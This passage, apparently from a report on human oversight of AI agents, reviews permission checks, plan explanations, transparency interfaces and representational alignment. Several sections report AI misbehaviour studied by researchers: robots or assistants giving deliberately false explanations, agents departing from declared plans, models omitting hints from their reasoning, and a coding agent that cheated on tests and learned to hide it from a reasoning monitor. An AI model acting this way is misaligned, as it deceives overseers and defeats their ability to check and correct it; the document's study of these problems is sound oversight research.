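Most AI agents also contain ordinary software that controls what the neural network may do, and this part does have a short list of states. The clinic manager's agent, for instance, might be able to read, move and delete bookings, and message patients. Suppose the permission software can allow each of these four actions, refuse it or require the manager's approval, which gives 81 combinations. If the agent can also be idle, working, waiting for approval or stopped, there are at most 324 states, which a checker could explore in moments.

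The analyst wouldn't need to predict the neural network's requests, because she could treat them as events that may come at any time and in any order. Rushby treats the aircraft's movements similarly, and his description even allows the aircraft to reach an altitude before coming near it. He points out that if a description allows more behaviour than is possible but contains no surprise of this kind, the real system, which can do less, contains none either. For the agent, this means the manager's expectations about permissions would hold whatever the neural network requested, as long as every action went through the permission software. They wouldn't hold if the agent could also open the booking database directly, much as the coding agent could read files that its user thought were off limits.

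Such a check could find a software version of the two HOLD states. Suppose the manager approves a deletion and her screen shows "Approved". Under one setting, the approval covers only that deletion, and the agent will ask again before the next. Under another, which the receptionist switched on last week, it covers all deletions until midnight. The manager has seen nothing that tells her which setting is on, so the screen needs to show how long the approval lasts.

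The full-control test alone might miss this problem, because an interface can pass even if users expect observations that never come. Here, the manager expects a request for approval. If the agent makes the second deletion without showing it on her screen, she sees nothing that contradicts her model. The analyst would catch the problem by listing "deletions need approval" and "deletions don't need approval" as modes that the manager must be able to tell apart. For oversight, the task specification therefore has to include what the system may do without asking, as well as what the user can make it do.

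The same tools could help when the vendor updates the agent. Rushby suggests testing a pilot's model of one aircraft, such as the A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to find what conversion training should cover. The vendor could test last month's user model against this month's permission software and tell customers about every sequence in which the two differ. The manager would still have to judge whether the agent had chosen the right bookings to delete, since both versions of the software would treat a deletion the same way whichever patient it affected.

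## Explanation as model reconciliation

A permission check tells the clinic manager what her agent may do, but she still has to judge the plans it makes within those limits. A good plan can look wrong to her if her picture of the situation differs from the agent's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a system should explain a plan by correcting the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it. Earlier planning programs mostly justified a plan in terms of their own model, which helps an engineer who knows that model but may mean little to anyone else.

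### The condition an explanation must meet

The theory comes from automated planning, in which a program looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its model contains the starting situation, the goal, and each action's cost, preconditions and effects. Suppose a robot has found a plan π that is optimal, meaning that no plan is cheaper, in its own model M_R. The human judges the plan using M_H, which is her idea of the robot's model, and there she can find a cheaper one:

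C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

C(π, M) is what the plan costs according to model M, and counts as infinite if the plan would fail. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that would work. An explanation is a set of changes, E, to the human's model. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the model she ends up with:

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Every change in E must bring her model into line with the robot's. The robot can therefore leave things out, but it can't say anything its own model contradicts.

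Telling her every difference between the models always gives a complete explanation, but it may be very long. The robot could instead mention only the differences that concern actions in its plan. This explanation is easy to compute but may be incomplete, because the plan she thinks is better may use other actions. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore look for the shortest complete explanation, which they call minimally complete.

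### A robot that tucks its arm

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which can topple if it drives without first tucking in the arm and lowering its torso. Suppose it has to carry a block across a room, and each action costs 1. The human expects three steps: pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot takes four, because it tucks its arm before moving. She does not know three facts that are in the robot's model:

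- **Arm rule:** the robot can move only with its arm tucked.
- **Torso rule:** the robot can move only with its torso lowered.
- **Tucking effect:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

She does know that the robot has a separate "crouch" action that lowers the torso. The table shows how the robot's plan would look to her after each possible explanation:

| What the robot tells her | Shortest plan she can find | How the robot's four-step plan looks |
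| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 steps | Wasteful |
| Arm rule | 4 steps | Optimal |
| Torso rule | 4 steps, with a crouch | Impossible |
| Tucking effect | 3 steps | Wasteful |
| Arm rule and torso rule | 5 steps, with a tuck and a crouch | Impossible |
| Arm rule and tucking effect | 4 steps | Optimal |
| Torso rule and tucking effect | 4 steps, with a tuck or a crouch | Optimal |
| All three | 4 steps | Optimal |

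The arm rule is enough to make the plan optimal, so it is the minimally complete explanation. But if she then learned the torso rule on its own, she would think the robot had to tuck its arm and also crouch, and its plan would look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later disclosure of the remaining differences can overturn it. They give the torso rule and the tucking effect as the shortest monotonic explanation for Fetch.

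The need for two facts follows from the paper's definitions. The arm rule is the only single fact that makes the plan optimal, but the plan stops being optimal once the human also learns the torso rule. A pair that includes the tucking effect is safe because adding the one remaining fact completes the robot's own model, in which the plan is optimal. By this reasoning, the arm rule and the tucking effect would also work, although the paper doesn't mention that pair.

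The two pairs are equally good by the formal standard, which covers only the plan the robot proposes. They are not equally good for someone who may have to take over and order a different plan. If she knows only the torso rule and the tucking effect, she will accept the robot's plan but think that crouching would have worked as well. She might then tell the robot to crouch and drive off with its arm still out. If she knows the arm rule, she will tell it to tuck its arm, which also lowers the torso whether or not she knows that.

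### Finding the explanation, or avoiding the need for one

To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the human's model and tries changing one fact, then two, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the changed model. For a monotonic explanation, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out of the explanation. Both searches require solving a new planning problem for each model tested, and ten differences between the human's and robot's models give 1,024 possible models.

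Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search by deleting random preconditions and effects from the human's model. In a block-stacking task, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and from 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. The explanations were often much shorter than a full list of the differences. Two or three facts out of ten were enough in block stacking, and one or two out of ten in a rover task, but a logistics task required four or five out of five. A faster version of the search, which replaced the full test of optimality with simpler checks, gave only three facts in two logistics problems that needed five.

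The robot can also avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that the human already expects, which researchers call explicable planning. Fetch can't do this, because the three-step plan would break both rules about moving. Even when the robot can carry out the expected plan, that plan may be less efficient. In a set of simulated search-and-rescue problems, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an explanation of 2.5 facts. Plans that matched the human's expectations needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed an explanation of one fact.

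Explicable planning could still be worthwhile if the overseer's attention is scarcer than the robot's time. But it leaves her model as wrong as before. A commander who has only seen a robot take the routes she expected won't know that half the corridors on her map are blocked.

### The search-and-rescue studies

Those costs come from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title. In its scenario, a robot is inside a damaged building and a human commander is outside with a floor plan from before the disaster. Since then, rubble has blocked some paths, and others may have opened.

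The first study tested whether people explain plans as the theory proposes. Students took the robot's role and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. The researchers asked 12 students to show that each route would work and was the best available. Most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another 10 students had the same task but also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce minimally complete explanations, but they may not do so without a reason to be brief. The first group may have had little reason, since the full lists were fairly short and nobody was in a hurry.

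Some participants added things that the theory leaves out, such as comparing the route with a particular alternative the teammate might have in mind, or adding up the costs of both. Participants in the first group were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role and saw 12 maps each. They decided whether the robot's route was the best one or merely one that would work. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without losing points. The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

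These results are weaker evidence than they seem. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best, so someone who believed every explanation would have made no mistakes. The results are more informative for the maps on which some participants got an explanation showing only that the route would work. People usually answered correctly there too, so they weren't simply approving everything. But none of the routes was impossible, so the study can't show whether the growing trust would have survived a bad plan. The study also had no group that judged the same routes without explanations.

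The reported totals don't match the size of the study either. The paper counts 382 cases that required an explanation, 25 with compromise plans and 40 with explicable plans. These add up to 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324. The counts may overlap or include other data, but the paper does not explain the difference.

### What the robot has to know about its listener

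The method depends on the robot having the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn this model, but assumed for the time being that it was available in the same formal language as the robot's own. This is reasonable in the rescue scenario, because the robot can have a copy of the commander's floor plan. The clinic's agent may know which version of the calendar the manager last opened, but it can't know what she remembers of it. Inferring her beliefs from her behaviour is difficult for the same reasons as inferring her goals.

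Monotonic explanations offer some protection against this uncertainty. Suppose Fetch's listener already knows the torso rule, but the robot's model of her leaves it out. The one-fact explanation would then backfire, because adding the arm rule would make the plan look impossible to her. Explaining both the arm rule and the tucking effect would work whichever of the three facts she already knew. That explanation might still fail if she held a false belief missing from the robot's model of her, such as that the battery was too low for the trip.

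The method also assumes that the human can reason as well as the planner. If a plan has four steps, she can see that nothing shorter would work, but if it has forty, she might know every relevant fact and still be unable to tell. In the second rescue study, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. They had nothing to learn about the building, but may have been unable or unwilling to compare all the routes.

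*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, separates model reconciliation from "inference reconciliation", which helps a person who has the right facts see what follows from them. One approach to inference reconciliation is to let the person name the plan they expected. The system then only has to show that its own plan is at least as good, which is much easier to follow than a comparison with every possible plan. Another approach is to simplify the problem by leaving out details. The survey also cites evidence that people value some explanations more than others that are formally equivalent, so the number of facts in an explanation is a poor guide to which one to give.

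In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) concede that the method treats people as perfectly rational. They cite the user studies as evidence that it is useful anyway, but say that researchers are still far from accurately modeling the limits of human reasoning.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a doctoral thesis, applies model reconciliation to cases in which a person expects the system to find a plan but none exists. It covers systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change, such as one that monitors a water level. The explanation draws on a set of constraints that can't all hold together, but could if any one of them were removed. A person can check a small set like this without comparing plan costs or considering every possible plan.

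### When the explanation is false

An explanation can satisfy the formal condition and still mislead, because the condition compares the human's model with the robot's, not with the world. Suppose the driver knows that the bridge her navigation system still shows has been demolished. She asks why the route goes that way, and the system tells her that the bridge is open. If she believes it, the explanation has replaced a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that she might instead reject the explanation and get the system to change its model. But their method only calculates changes to the human's model, so it doesn't cover how she would do that.

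A system could also mislead someone deliberately. If a programmer removes the requirement that every change agree with the robot's model, the same search will cover false statements as well as true ones, and the shortest explanation it finds may be false. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a rescuer whose teammate asks why he is taking a winding route. An honest answer would involve several piles of rubble, but the single false statement that a certain door is blocked would explain the route just as well. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make her eat healthily.

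Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online what they thought of several such situations. In one version a human misled another human (49 people), in another a robot misled a human (50), and in the third a human misled a robot (48). About 60 per cent approved of the lie about the door when it was told to a robot. When participants heard that the teammate would later find out, approval disappeared except where the teammate was a robot. Across all the situations, participants were split between approval and disapproval, and their opinions were almost identical whether a human or a robot misled the human.

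Participants were much happier with an explanation that was true but wasn't the real reason for the route, namely that the two halves of the building were not connected on the upper part of the map. Only 15 per cent opposed it when both teammates were human. But this kind of answer is also risky for oversight, because it gives the commander a false idea of how her teammate chooses routes, and she may rely on that idea when she predicts the next one. The study asked only about hypothetical cases, so it measured what people find acceptable and did not test whether they would notice a false explanation.

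A human who is free to correct the robot can catch its errors and lies if she has her own evidence, as the driver does about the bridge. The rescue commander, however, depends on the robot for information about the building, and a false explanation that makes its route look optimal gives her no reason to ask for more. Because the search selects explanations that will make her agree, she would need an independent way to check them, such as the robot's camera feed or a second robot.

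### Using language models

Language models may remove the need for a formal model of the human. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, work with a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. Their system infers the mismatch from the user's question. Someone who asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently assumes that the robot has detected the cup. A language model searches the robot's records in four steps:

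1. Does the robot's database include this kind of object?
2. Can the robot do what the user asked about after all?
3. Has it detected such an object in the room?
4. Is an unmet precondition blocking the action?

The search stops at the first step that explains the problem, and the robot tells the user what it found. If the user disagrees, for example by saying, "But the microwave is open!", the system changes the robot's record to match. If the robot has missed an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view. The 2017 method treats the robot's model as right and leaves out this kind of correction. The opposite risk here is that the user may be mistaken, since the system accepts her word about the microwave without checking.

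Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 simulated episodes, running each three times. In every run, it correctly explained why an object was missing from the robot's records. It was right about unmet preconditions 79 per cent of the time and about how to recover 78 per cent of the time. Many of the errors about preconditions came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, the language model sometimes mistook a kitchen cabinet, listed under its IKEA product name, for an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on preconditions to 92 per cent. A model that had the camera image but none of the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tests.

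The scores average one researcher's grades with those of the language model that ran the system. The two sets agreed closely, but neither grader was independent. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help users. The system explains why the robot can't do something now, but the researchers leave the original question of why a long plan is the best one to future work. The system also responds only to questions, so a user who has a false belief but sees no reason to ask will keep it.

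In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested a conversational system with users. The system explained conflicts between goals, which is a different task from reconciling models but raises the same question of whether conversation makes a planner's explanations more useful. An ordinary planning program worked out which goals were incompatible. Language models translated the user's questions into formal terms and the program's answers into English.

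The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, choosing among 19 goals with 224 conflicts between them. Half could ask questions in their own words, while the others picked from a fixed list and got answers from templates. The first group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. However, they scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27, against 20.5 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

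In the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The questions may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more and planned better. The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its English answers were faithful to the planner's results. In the original theory, every statement in an explanation has to agree with the robot's model, and a language model that rewords or summarises the explanation can violate this requirement without anyone noticing.

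## Transparency and interface features

An explanation changes what an overseer believes about one plan. For the rest of the job, she depends on what the interface shows her and lets her do, and designers could easily show her more than she has time to read. Coactive design, the method the Delft group recommends, gives them a way to choose what to include. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) start from how people and machines depend on each other in a task, and derive three requirements. Each party must be able to observe the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge, predict its actions well enough to rely on them, and direct it, whether by a command or just a warning. The aim is to provide just enough of each to support the work, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

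### Working out what to communicate

One example is a robot that avoids obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive over one. For a person to help with that judgement, she must be able to see the obstacle, the robot must reliably ask her before it goes on, and her answer must change what it does. The robot's designer, Terrence Fong, met all three requirements by having the robot send a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer.

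The same reasoning works for an agent that edits a shared code base. Suppose the agent has to change how a company's software stores dates, and its overseer maintains code that several teams use. The designer divides the job into steps and asks how well the agent can do each one alone, and what the overseer could add:

| Step | The agent alone | What the overseer can add | What the interface must provide, and when |
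| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find everything that uses dates | Usually reliable | She knows of a script stored elsewhere. | A list of what it found, which she can add to, before it edits anything |
| Avoid code that colleagues are rewriting | Unable, because their work isn't in the code base yet | She knows who is working on what. | A list of files it will change, with a way to exclude some, before it starts |
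| Make the edits | Reliable | Very little | Nothing until it finishes |
| Run the tests | Reliable | Nothing | The results, and any tests it altered, before the next step |
| Decide whether other teams can accept the change | Not authorised | The decision | A pause, with a list of the effects on other teams |

A live view of the agent typing isn't in the table because the overseer has nothing to add at that step. Johnson and colleagues call a dependency "hard" if the work can't go ahead without it, as with the overseer's final decision, and "soft" if it only makes the work better or more reliable, as with her memory of the stray script. The analysis has to change with the system. If an update made the agent's edits less reliable, the overseer would need to see more of them.

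The overseer's colleagues also depend on the agent, although they don't supervise it. Lindley and colleagues had agents in their own repository put markers around the text they added and link that text to a ledger, so that nobody would mistake it for a colleague's work.

Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in a contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. Their team first automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed, because the robot couldn't tell whether it was holding the hose and the operator no longer had a chance to check. The team then played the recording one step at a time with a preview of each action, so the operator could see a mistake coming but could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat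 or skip a step. During the contest's five hose runs, half of the 50 recorded scripts needed intervention and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight.

The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The result doesn't show how much the design method contributed, because the team had other strengths, including walking software it had worked hard on. Engineers still use the method, for example in the supervision interfaces described in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). But controlled evidence is scarce. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, none of which tested the coactive model.

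### Three levels of transparency

Eight of those experiments used a model called situation-awareness-based agent transparency. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, match each part with a level of information:

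1. What the agent is doing and trying to achieve.
2. Its reasons, and the constraints it is taking into account.
3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

The date-changing agent might report that it is editing the billing code, that the edit is necessary because the old format can't record time zones, and that it expects two monthly reports to need updating. These levels help an overseer observe and predict, but she needs separate controls to direct the agent. The 2018 version of the model therefore adds communication from the person to the agent.

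In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had an agent recommend two plans for each unmanned-vehicle mission. Its advice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended. People performed better and trusted the agent more when it was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting more workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a modified display, people again performed best with the most information, but they responded more slowly.

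Adding detail to an explanation can also undo its benefit, as happened in an experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and a third saw both of these and the age of the information, such as "1 hour". Participants who saw the reason without the age chose the best routes and were the least inclined to accept whatever RoboLeader suggested. Those who also saw the age did about as well as those given no reason, yet both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that did best. Chen and colleagues suspect that the age was hard to interpret, since hour-old fog may or may not have cleared.

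Workload rose with transparency in only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. The benefits of transparency were clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals or could take over from it, and unclear when they only watched. Three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators suggest that it matters where the information appears. In the two that put information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster and reported less workload. The third, which put information about a plant-wide agent on separate screens, found no benefit, and its operators noticed fewer irregularities. That agent did a different job, so the separate screens may not fully explain the result. The evidence is also limited because the reviewed experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of them used people with no expertise in the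 task.

More recent experiments, in which people choose unmanned vehicles for missions, have tried to isolate what helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that greater transparency helped people use advice more accurately, sped up correct decisions and reduced workload. Labelling the advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), varied the information and the recommendations separately. More information made people faster and more trusting, but it improved their decisions only when the system also recommended a vehicle. The effects are moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that transparency improved accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations in earlier experiments by the same researchers.

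### Constraints and forces

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial plants around 1990, shows operators the limits of the work and leaves out the machine's reasoning. For air traffic controllers, such a display can mark every heading and speed that would bring an aircraft too close to another. A controller can then judge any manoeuvre, whether she or the computer proposed it.

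In *Ecological Interface Design* (2017), Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues had 16 people supervise automated advice that was sometimes based on faulty data. Showing explicitly how the limits related to particular aircraft helped participants detect and diagnose the faults in complex traffic. It also seems to have encouraged them to take over when nothing was wrong. An overseer who can see several safe options may be less willing to accept the one the system recommends.

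Johnson's team built something similar into its robot interface. The operator positioned a virtual arm on the screen, which was green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. The operator used this virtual arm for 99 per cent of arm commands in the hose task. The other 1 per cent, in which the operator moved individual joints, saved three of the five runs from failure. A display shows only the constraints its designer described, so it is worth keeping a cruder control for cases the designer missed. The equivalent for the code base would be a map, generated from the code by ordinary software, showing which other programs depend on each file. The overseer could use it to judge the agent's plan without relying on the agent's account of that plan.

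In haptic shared control, a car applies continuous force to the steering wheel to guide the driver towards its intended path. The driver can feel which way the car is steering and overrule it by pushing harder, so the wheel lets her observe, predict and direct the car at once. In *Sharing Control With Haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested this with 42 drivers on simulated bends. Compared with driving unaided, the drivers reversed the direction of steering 16 per cent less often, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11 per cent smaller. Full automation reduced that deviation by 35 per cent, but left drivers with nothing to do except watch.

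Steering activity measures physical effort, so these results provide little evidence about mental workload. The forces also have to suit the driver, as the Delft simulator study suggested. And a driver can't tell from a push to the left whether the car has detected a pothole or misread a road marking. The method suits tasks in which person and machine continuously adjust the same thing, which they don't do when editing code.

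### Why explanations often disappoint

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people who are about as accurate as the AI. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school admission test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results significantly more than showing only the AI's confidence did.

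An explanation can help someone catch an error only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Many don't, because a system can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. An explanation such as "dense fog ahead" is more useful because the operator can check it against a camera or a weather report. Even a minimal explanation of a plan needs to be checked this way.

People may also fail to think about an explanation that could have helped them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a problem before they rely on the AI. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Depending on the design, they decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants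 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. Lindley and colleagues also point out the extra burden on users. An overseer who has to commit to a judgement fifty times a day may start clicking through, so it makes sense to save cognitive forcing for decisions like the one about other teams.

Both studies predate today's chatbots, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found the same main problem. When 308 people answered questions with help from a language model, explanations increased their reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check.

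### An agent's plan and its written reasoning

Many agents now state a plan before they start, which gives the overseer a chance to correct it before anything has changed. But the plan tells her about the agent's future behaviour only if the agent carries it out. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three openly available models. Each model wrote a plan, which then went into the instructions for an ordinary agent built on the same model. A program checked whether the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. These are the percentages of runs that passed:

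| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |

In software repair, Qwen3.6 kept to 48 per cent of its shortest plans but only 4 per cent of those with more than ten steps, which an overseer would find hardest to follow by watching.

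The test is strict, because swapping two steps counts as failure even if the agent had just discovered a good reason to do so. None of the models was a leading commercial one, and those may follow their plans more closely. Still, the overseer of the code base can't rely on an approved plan to predict what the agent will do. She cares whether it departs from the parts she relied on. She may not care if it edits the files in a different order, but she needs to know at once if it edits a file that wasn't on the list. Ordinary software can compare each edit with the list and stop the agent if the file isn't on it.

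Oota and colleagues also built software that enforces the type of plan the model has chosen. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent in software repair. Following a plan may not account for all of the gain on household tasks, because the best method there tried several plans separately and kept the most promising result. This is difficult to do on a live system.

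Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text reads like a record of why the model did something, but it can leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

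A model's written reasoning can expose problems. At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a second model caught a coding agent cheating on its tests far more often when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they also trained the agent to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. These findings may not apply to the much newer models released since.

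The overseer should treat the agent's written reasoning as one-sided evidence. If the agent writes that it will change a test to make it pass, she has a good reason to stop it. If its reasoning looks sensible, she has learned much less, because the reasoning might look the same if something were wrong.

### What belongs on the overseer's screen

The features most likely to improve the overseer's mental model let her compare the agent with evidence other than its own account. The list of files is useful because software can check every edit against it, and the map of dependent programs is useful because it comes from the code. Test results also help if she can see whether the agent altered the tests. Reasons and forecasts are worth including if they include facts she can check while she can still act on what she finds.

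A fluent justification, a general statement of confidence or a plan the agent isn't held to may raise an overseer's trust without helping her predict the agent's next mistake. RoboLeader's users reported more trust in the conditions where they chose worse routes, so a designer can't use satisfaction or trust to decide what to display. The transparency experiments mostly involved short decisions by people new to the task, so they provide much less evidence about someone who has supervised the same agent for months and learned to skim whatever it displays.

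## Measuring representational alignment between people and neural networks

An interface shows an overseer what a system did and what it plans to do, but not how the system groups the items it processes. Researchers can examine this grouping more directly by measuring representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a neural network, internally organise the same items in similar ways. A high score seems to be evidence that an overseer and a system have compatible representations, though the strength of that evidence depends on what goes into the score.

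### Comparing distances instead of codes

A neural network turns a photograph of a dog into a long list of numbers, called activations. A person's brain responds to the same photograph with a pattern of neural activity. Nobody knows in advance which number corresponds to which neuron, and finding out usually takes a separate experiment. *Representational geometry* explains that researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the distances between items within each system. For example, two systems with entirely different codes can both represent a dog as closer to a wolf than to a car.

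Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this in four steps:

1. Show both systems the same items and record their responses. For a network, these are its activations. For a person, they can be brain scans or judgements of how alike the items are.
2. Calculate how far apart each system's responses to every pair of items are. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity.
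3. Put each system's distances in a table with a row and a column for every item. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe this table as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises.
4. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair once.

Many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation for the last step, which compares only the order of the distances:

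ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the ranks that the two systems give a pair. Suppose a person and two networks rank the distances between a dog, a wolf, a cat and a car, with 1 for the closest pair:

| Pair | Person | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wolf and cat | 3 | 2 | 3 |
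| Dog and car | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Wolf and car | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 5 | 2 |

For network A, the squared differences are 0, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 210, or 0.77. Like the person, network A ranks any two animals as more alike than an animal and a car, and it differs only in the order of the pairs within each of those two groups. Network B also scores 0.77, but it places the cat closer to the car than to either of the other animals. This difference could matter a great deal to the driver of a car that brakes automatically, but the correlation doesn't show it.

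It also hides how large the distances are, because the ranks would be the same whether the cat was slightly or vastly closer to the wolf than to the car. With only six pairs, a random ordering would score 0.77 or more about 5 per cent of the time. Real studies use many more items. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 images, which make 6,903 pairs, to compare a network's layers with people's brain responses.

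Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), starts from similarities instead of distances. In its simplest form, the researcher multiplies a network's activations for two items, number by number, and adds up the results. Doing this for every pair, including each item with itself, gives a table K for one system and L for the other. The researcher then centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero, and calculates:

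CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

The sums cover every entry in the tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly enlarging one system's whole arrangement doesn't change it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) explains why CKA caught on. When Kornblith's group trained identical networks from different random starting points, CKA was the only measure they tried that could identify the corresponding layers.

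Researchers can apply CKA to people by recording their brain activity, but odd-one-out tasks only require people to make a choice. A participant sees three objects and picks the one that least belongs, which implies that the other two are the most alike. Researchers can give a network the same test by treating the two objects with the closest representations as the pair and the third as the odd one out. In the example, network A's choices match the person's on all four possible triplets. Network B's choices match on only two, because its odd one out is the dog in the group of dog, cat and car, and the wolf in the group of wolf, cat and car. The networks therefore score 100 and 50 per cent on this measure, even though they have the same rank correlation. Guessing would score 33 per cent on average.

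The largest studies of this kind use 1,854 everyday objects, which make over a billion triplets, so nobody can collect a choice for each. Hebart and colleagues gathered 1.46 million choices in 2020 and fitted a model to predict the others. It gives every object a short list of numbers, from which it calculates a similarity S for each pair. The probability that people will keep objects a and b together and reject c is:

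P = exp(S_ab) ÷ (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

The model needed 49 numbers per object, and people could interpret each one. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* uses a later version with 66. It defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people would keep them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. It then uses RSA to compare the resulting table of similarities with brain scans.

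### A common framework

Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists developed these methods largely separately and under different names. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common description with five parts: the items, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, any transformation of those measurements, and the function that turns them into a score. In the example, the items are four photographs, the systems are a person and a network, the measurements are her judgements and its activations, there is no transformation, and the function is Spearman's correlation. Changing any of the five can change the score, so "this network is 0.77 aligned with people" means little unless all five are specified.

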